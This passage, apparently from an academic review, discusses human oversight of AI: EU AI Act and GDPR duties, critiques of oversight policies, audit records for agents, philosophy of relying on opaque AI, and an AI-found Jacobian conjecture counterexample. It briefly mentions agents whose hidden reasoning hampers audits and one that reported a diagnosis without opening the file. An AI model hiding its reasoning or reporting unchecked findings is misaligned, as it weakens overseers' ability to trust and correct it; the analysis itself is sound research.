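The same regulation weakened the literacy rule, which used to require organisations to ensure that staff knew enough. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the national authorities supervising the Act gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already in use when the postponed duties begin will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore avoid these duties by introducing a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and not significantly changing its design.

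The Act's high-risk list includes tools that assess whether a person is creditworthy but excludes those that detect financial fraud, so even an important system like the shop's fraud screen would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers some decisions that the AI Act doesn't. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

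An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely they were to repay. The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Without this ruling, the agency could say that the lender had made the decision, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

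By the same reasoning, if a bank employee asks an AI about an applicant and nearly always follows its answer, the AI's output could count as the decision, even if the employee has final authority on paper. When an AI refuses clear cases itself and passes doubtful ones to staff, Article 22 applies most directly to the clear cases, where nobody has looked at the application. It wouldn't cover an alert about a full disk, and probably not a refused order for shoes, because the effect on the customer is too small.

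### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm. He reviewed 41 of them and concluded that they rely on people for tasks that the evidence suggests people do badly, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and knowing when to override it. The presence of a person can then make a flawed system look acceptable and let the agencies and companies behind it avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the system.

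The AI Act requires overseers to have training, authority and a way to stop the system, which partly answers the criticism that it asks only for a person's presence. But awareness of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study followed wrong verdicts despite warnings. A company could also meet a requirement to train its reviewers without measuring how many errors they catch.

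Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are often unreliable and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail. He also distinguishes oversight in which a person helps make a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. Interpreting flagged cases belongs to the first kind and auditing settled cases to the second. A rule that covers only the first would therefore leave the 270 unseen errors uncorrected.

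Anthropic objects to laws that would require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. It argues that such laws would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Its data on experienced users give this some support, although Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. The data don't show whether users who stopped approving each action caught as many mistakes.

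A human reviewer can be useful even if they don't improve accuracy. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may want to explain a circumstance missing from the records, and a reviewer with authority to change the decision can listen. This is a good reason to provide human review, but it doesn't justify assuming that the reviewer will catch errors nobody has complained about.

Green's criticism is most convincing where nobody has tested the oversight. Human review sometimes works. For example, people raised overall accuracy by judging the sentences that Google DeepMind's fact-checker rated most doubtful. Green's proposal would allow this kind of oversight if an agency could show similar evidence for its own system.

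### Records for tracing an outcome

To match blame to control, an investigator must know who could have done what. When an AI serves as an explanatory tool, the investigator needs a record of the question, the version of the AI, the data it read, its answer and what the engineer checked before acting. The final answer alone isn't enough, because an agent's early mistakes can spread through later steps, as Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. They also warn that hidden reasoning makes agents harder to audit.

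*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that would include a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of the tools it used, and hashes of the evidence, which are short codes computed from the contents of files. If someone later alters a file, its code will no longer match. Matching codes can show that the evidence is unchanged, but not that the agent looked at everything relevant or gave a faithful explanation. Raza and colleagues haven't yet tested the record in working systems.

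In the human-as-interpreter arrangement, the most important records are those of cases that no person handled. The monitor has to save its classification and confidence for every case, including those it closed. The organisation also needs to record the threshold, who chose it and on what evidence, and the results of any audits. For flagged cases, the organisation should save what the person saw, because an engineer can't reasonably answer for a log line that the monitor left out.

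Suppose the monitor closes hundreds of wallet errors as "bank offline" in March. The records show that its confidence was 99%, above the 90% threshold that a manager approved in January using test cases from before the shop accepted the wallet. An investigator can ask why nobody repeated the test when the wallet went live. Without these records, the only name in the file might be that of the engineer on shift.

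Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, these systems will have to record events automatically, and providers and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be long enough for a payment failure, but a cancer missed at screening can take up to two years to be discovered. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have the AI's record of the mammogram, unless other rules had required it to keep one.

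## Whether the human understands the system

An investigator with complete logs can trace what the monitor did with the wallet errors and still not understand why payments failed. An engineer can also repair a fault without understanding it. Suppose an AI reports that the fraud screen has run out of database connections, the engineer adds more, and payments resume. The engineer now knows what was wrong because the AI told them and was right, but they may still not understand the failure.

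### Knowing that and understanding why

Understanding why something happened includes being able to answer new questions about it, such as whether payments would have failed with half as many customers, or whether restarting the fraud screen would have helped and for how long. An engineer who can only repeat the AI's answer can't answer these, but one who understands that each fraud check holds a connection open while it waits for a slow query can work out that a restart would free the connections and that they would soon run out again. The engineer could ask the AI each question instead, but would only be accepting more facts on its authority.

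Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, divide understanding into three capacities: explaining a claim along with its assumptions and limits, challenging it and rejecting it if necessary, and keeping the skills to do both without depending on a particular AI. These capacities help little if the explanation is false, so tests of faithful explanation also matter.

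A person can also understand one failure without understanding the system. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart distinguishes grasping the explanation of a phenomenon from grasping how the parts of a whole subject depend on one another. Someone who uses an AI as an explanatory tool collects explanations one failure at a time and may never connect them. Interpreting flagged cases has a similar limit, because the person mostly sees the system when it is behaving oddly.

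### Relying on other people's reasons

People hold most of their beliefs on authority. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of his belief that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he had no evidence. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A does, then B has good reasons to believe it too. B's reasons concern A's training and inquiries, and B may be unable to follow A's evidence. A may in turn rely on someone else, but this chain has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with cruder, less reliable beliefs.

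Hardwig also says that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for the claim itself. Moretti disagrees in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. He seems right in the everyday sense of "evidence", since a doctor's diagnosis should make a patient more confident that they have the condition. But B still depends on A having done the work.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper on charmed particles with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it.

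If A is an AI, an engineer has good reasons to accept its diagnosis when it has done well on similar failures. But in one of the diagnosis tests described earlier, an agent correctly reported an artificial delay in a program's code without opening the file. An engineer who accepted that diagnosis would have been rational and right, even though nobody in the chain had the evidence.

When a person interprets uncertain cases, the person and the AI depend on each other. The shop relies on the engineer's reading of the flagged alerts, and the engineer can have the evidence for that reading, except for anything the monitor left out. For the alerts that the monitor closes, there may be no person who has the evidence.

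### Dividing up the search

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) argues that a community can do better when its members pursue different approaches, even if some of them have to pursue one that looks less promising.

Suppose ten research groups are looking for a treatment and can choose between two approaches. If all ten take the better one, they have a 60% chance of success. If seven take it and three take the other, the chances are 55% and 25%. Assuming the approaches succeed or fail independently:

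chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 66%

If every group backed the approach more likely to succeed, they would lose those six points. Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can help prevent this, because a group that joins the less popular approach has fewer rivals. In the example, a group's chance of making the discovery is about 8% with either approach (55/7 or 25/3), so no group has much reason to switch.

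An AI can contribute to this more easily than it can replace Hardwig's expert, because the benefit comes from pursuing different approaches, which doesn't require anyone to trust or understand the AI. But Heidari and Mohseni warn that if all researchers ask one system which questions to pursue, the range of questions will narrow, though they accept that better systems might deliberately vary their assumptions. If three engineers investigating an outage all ask the same AI and start with the database, they are testing only one idea. They would do better to have the AI pursue a cause that none of them thinks is likely.

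The same applies to a shared classifier. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that when a measuring instrument learns from data, its training helps determine what counts as a measurement. Engineers who all receive alerts from one monitor start with its categories, even if they think very differently. LIGO was less exposed to this problem because its experts and volunteers identified the same new class of glitch largely independently.

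### Whether an AI can be a trusted colleague

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that an AI can't take a trusted colleague's place. On the view she examines, scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust one another, and trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. An AI can't answer for what it does, and she argues that people can't take proper responsibility for its workings if nobody can follow them.

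In *Of opaque oracles* (2025), Ortmann replies that reliance on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust. The example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can rely on it in a given context if trustworthy researchers have run tests that firmly establish its reliability there. People still have to trust those researchers, who need not know how the system works. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters accepts that science needs trust between people but denies that opacity stops them from taking responsibility for an AI. The manager who audits the monitor's closed alerts is taking roughly this kind of responsibility.

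These replies seem right about knowledge, within the range of the tests. Adobe's results over 250 alerts are a good reason to rely on its system for similar alerts, but not for errors from a payment method it has never encountered. Žliobaitė notes that scientists often adopt tools without knowing in detail how they fail outside the setting where their makers tested them. A human expert might recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and say so, whereas a classifier can be 99% confident about a wallet error. This may be part of what Duede means in arguing that the grounds for relying on AI differ from those for relying on an instrument or an expert.

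People can judge an explanation by its content, as well as by outside facts such as the AI's track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a model that only predicts to an oracle, which people can believe only because of such outside facts. If an AI's explanation says that a database is in read-only mode, an engineer can check the database instead of taking the AI's word for it.

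### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Paul Humphreys made the best-known case that opacity changes the human role. Ratti (2026) sets it out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. For Humphreys, a process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they can't know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. Boge and Paul Grünke added a stronger level, at which nobody could know them. A neural network builds internal representations that may match no human concept, so scientists may be unable to translate them into their own terms. Humphreys therefore thought that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise".

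This describes the human-as-interpreter arrangement quite well, at least for the thousands of alerts that no person reads. It fits the explanatory tool less well. The engineer can't follow the AI's workings but can inspect the database it identifies as the cause, just as they can check a colleague's diagnosis without knowing how the colleague reached it. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense.

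Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a lack of evidence linking a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent usually limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. She compared two opaque networks. One classifies skin lesions, and it can improve understanding because doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with disease. The other was said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and it can add little to understanding because evidence for a link was missing.

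Conversely, a rule that predicts payment failures from queue length is completely transparent but gives no understanding without evidence of how the two are connected. An explanatory tool needs evidence that the suspected cause really produces such failures, and an interpreter needs evidence that similar-looking cases have something real in common. LIGO's reviewers supplied such evidence when they matched glitches to microphone recordings of thunderstorms.

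Opacity still matters under Sullivan's argument, because people need some idea of what a model responds to before they can look for evidence linking it to the phenomenon. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos, biologists could collect excellent evidence about the animals' faces and never find the problem.

Ratti replies to Humphreys that opacity takes away control only for some scientific aims. He adapts the conditions of tracking and tracing from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of control. A method has to be responsive to the standards of its field, and at least one scientist has to be able to follow how it works by those standards. In cancer genomics, his main example, biologists who want to explain a cancer need to identify the parts of a mechanism and how they interact. The best-performing models use so many features that, he argues, nobody can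 translate them into such a mechanism. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and they can check the types a model produces against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model produced them.

On this view, an opaque monitor is acceptable for sorting alerts, as long as someone checks its categories against the faults engineers find. Opacity is a greater problem in an explanatory tool, because its purpose is to explain. The problem is worst when the system being studied is an AI model, because there is no database to inspect.

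Ratti warns that scientists who adopt machine learning may drift towards the aims it serves well, so that molecular biologists who were looking for mechanisms settle for classification. The warning applies to both arrangements. A shop that judges its monitor by the number of alerts closed could likewise stop asking why the same fault keeps coming back.

### Understanding as skill

According to Stuart, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills. Unlike a mere ability, a skill is learned and used intentionally. Anyone with good eyesight can see the marks on an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned to find a tumour among them. Stuart argues that explanatory understanding often depends on such skills, because hearing a correct explanation is not enough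 to grasp it.

He concludes that current AI systems have abilities but no understanding, since they can't be responsible for what they do. He concedes that this is contested, and a critic could fairly ask why credit should matter if a system answers every new question correctly. This objection is less of a problem for his account of human understanding. He allows that an AI can increase people's understanding as a tool or, in a limited sense, as a collaborator. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because its members' skills combine with the program's abilities.

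An engineer can become skilled with an explanatory tool by learning when it tends to guess and how to make it test a rival cause. Stuart counts this skill mainly as understanding of the tool, and derivatively as understanding of the system it is used on. Taking the tool away for a day would show how much of that understanding concerns the payment service. In the programming experiment described earlier, people who had delegated their coding to an AI did poorly on a quiz they took without it. An engineer who interprets flagged alerts gets direct practice with the service.

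People can also have a skill without being able to explain it. Someone might know from experience which three programs to restart, and in what order, without knowing why that works. Ting and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, still expect a view like Stuart's to suit AI. They write that twenty years ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on computer simulations as not doing real theory. Astronomers now accept simulations but still check them against observations.

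### The case for understanding held by people

Writing in October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni ask what would remain for people to do if AI were more accurate, less biased and more efficient than humans at the core tasks of science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without giving reasons. They think people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would have lost something science exists to provide. In their view, one indispensable aim of science is understanding that a human community shares, passes on to new members and uses for its own ends.

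They give three reasons why human understanding matters. It is valuable in itself. It lets people notice and correct failures, including the AI's. And a society can't really decide what to do with knowledge it can't question. They conclude that a research task should be delegated to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

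The most serious objection to requiring human understanding is that people could die waiting for a cure that AI alone might have found years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials while researchers try to explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. In an emergency, they would let a democratic process suspend the requirement for the research itself. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because money spent explaining one treatment can't go towards finding another.

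Hardwig's argument suggests another objection, that science has always depended on trust in things most scientists don't understand. One reply is that when a scientist relies on a human expert, the expert understands the result and can be questioned about it. When nobody understands an AI's result, the community has no one to question. A related complaint is that science is always losing understanding, since few researchers now calculate their statistics by hand. The reply is that specialists and teachers usually kept the understanding other researchers gave up, whereas AI can take over both a task and the checking of it without anyone keeping the understanding.

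They also don't rule out that a future AI could become a member of the community, but say that its understanding would still not be human. This follows from their definition, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the understanding has to be human. They have a better answer to the proposal that an AI with perfect knowledge of people's values should choose the research questions. Predicting an election with certainty would not replace holding it, because the result gets its authority from people having voted.

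Ortmann's view that established reliability is enough is partly compatible with that of Heidari and Mohseni, who accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge but deny that knowledge is the only aim of science. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge despite their opacity if such knowledge belongs to science as a whole and not to individuals. Someone who cares only about cures can consistently side with Ortmann. Heidari and Mohseni concede that the practical case for human understanding will weaken as people find better ways to confirm that AI is reliable.

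A payment service exists to take payments, so reliability is enough for most of its alerts. Understanding the system becomes important when a case falls outside the AI's tests and a person has to take over.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers label AI-found results as verified or understood. A verified result has passed a check that the field accepts. An understood result is one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They apply the distinction to the large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician could follow such a proof line by line and learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

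### A counterexample that needed explaining

The Jacobian conjecture is an example of how much work can lie between the roles of explanatory tool and interpreter. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X in July 2026 that the conjecture was false, after finding a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5.

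The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

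(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand; for the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

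The check showed that the conjecture was false, but not why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". For a map of this degree, the determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients that all need to vanish, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it so that as few steps as possible looked miraculous.

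His version starts with multiplication. Multiply a linear expression L = as + bt by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², and the product is a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of the three can play the part of L, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The three points in the check are such pairs. Apart from signs, they correspond to the three ways of choosing L from:

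s²t − ¼t³ = t(s − ½t)(s + ½t)

This explains why distant points can land in the same place. Nearby points can't, because Tao adds a condition that prevents L and Q from sharing a factor. If L is t, a small change to the pair leaves L close to t and well away from the other two factors, so we can still tell from the product which factor was L. The condition also rules out doubling L and halving Q, which would leave the product unchanged.

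The pairs also have to form an ordinary three-dimensional space, because the conjecture is about maps between such spaces. L and Q have five coefficients between them. Tao requires the cubic's s²t coefficient to be 1, which together with the earlier condition leaves two equations:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

Solutions to a pair of equations like this usually form something more complicated than ordinary space. Here, if a is not zero, the equations determine d and e from the other three coefficients. If a is zero, they reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can take any value. Tao shows that these two parts fit together, so that three freely chosen numbers describe every solution. Rewriting the multiplication in terms of those numbers gives the AI's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable.

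Someone who has followed this can answer questions that the check leaves open. For example, four points cannot land in the same place, because a cubic has at most three different linear factors. Another question is whether a different condition on the cubic would have worked as well. Tao found three essentially different kinds of condition, and only one gives an ordinary space. He can prove this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, is another attempt at an explanation. It accounts for which terms appear in the formula but not for their coefficients.

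The AI had helped to produce a correct result, but people still had to work out why it was correct. A model's uncertainty was not the reason the case came to Tao. He used a chatbot in this work too, to discuss the problem and confirm several of the calculations. By Heidari and Mohseni's test, this doesn't count against his understanding, because he and other mathematicians can explain, check and build on the finished argument without the chatbot.
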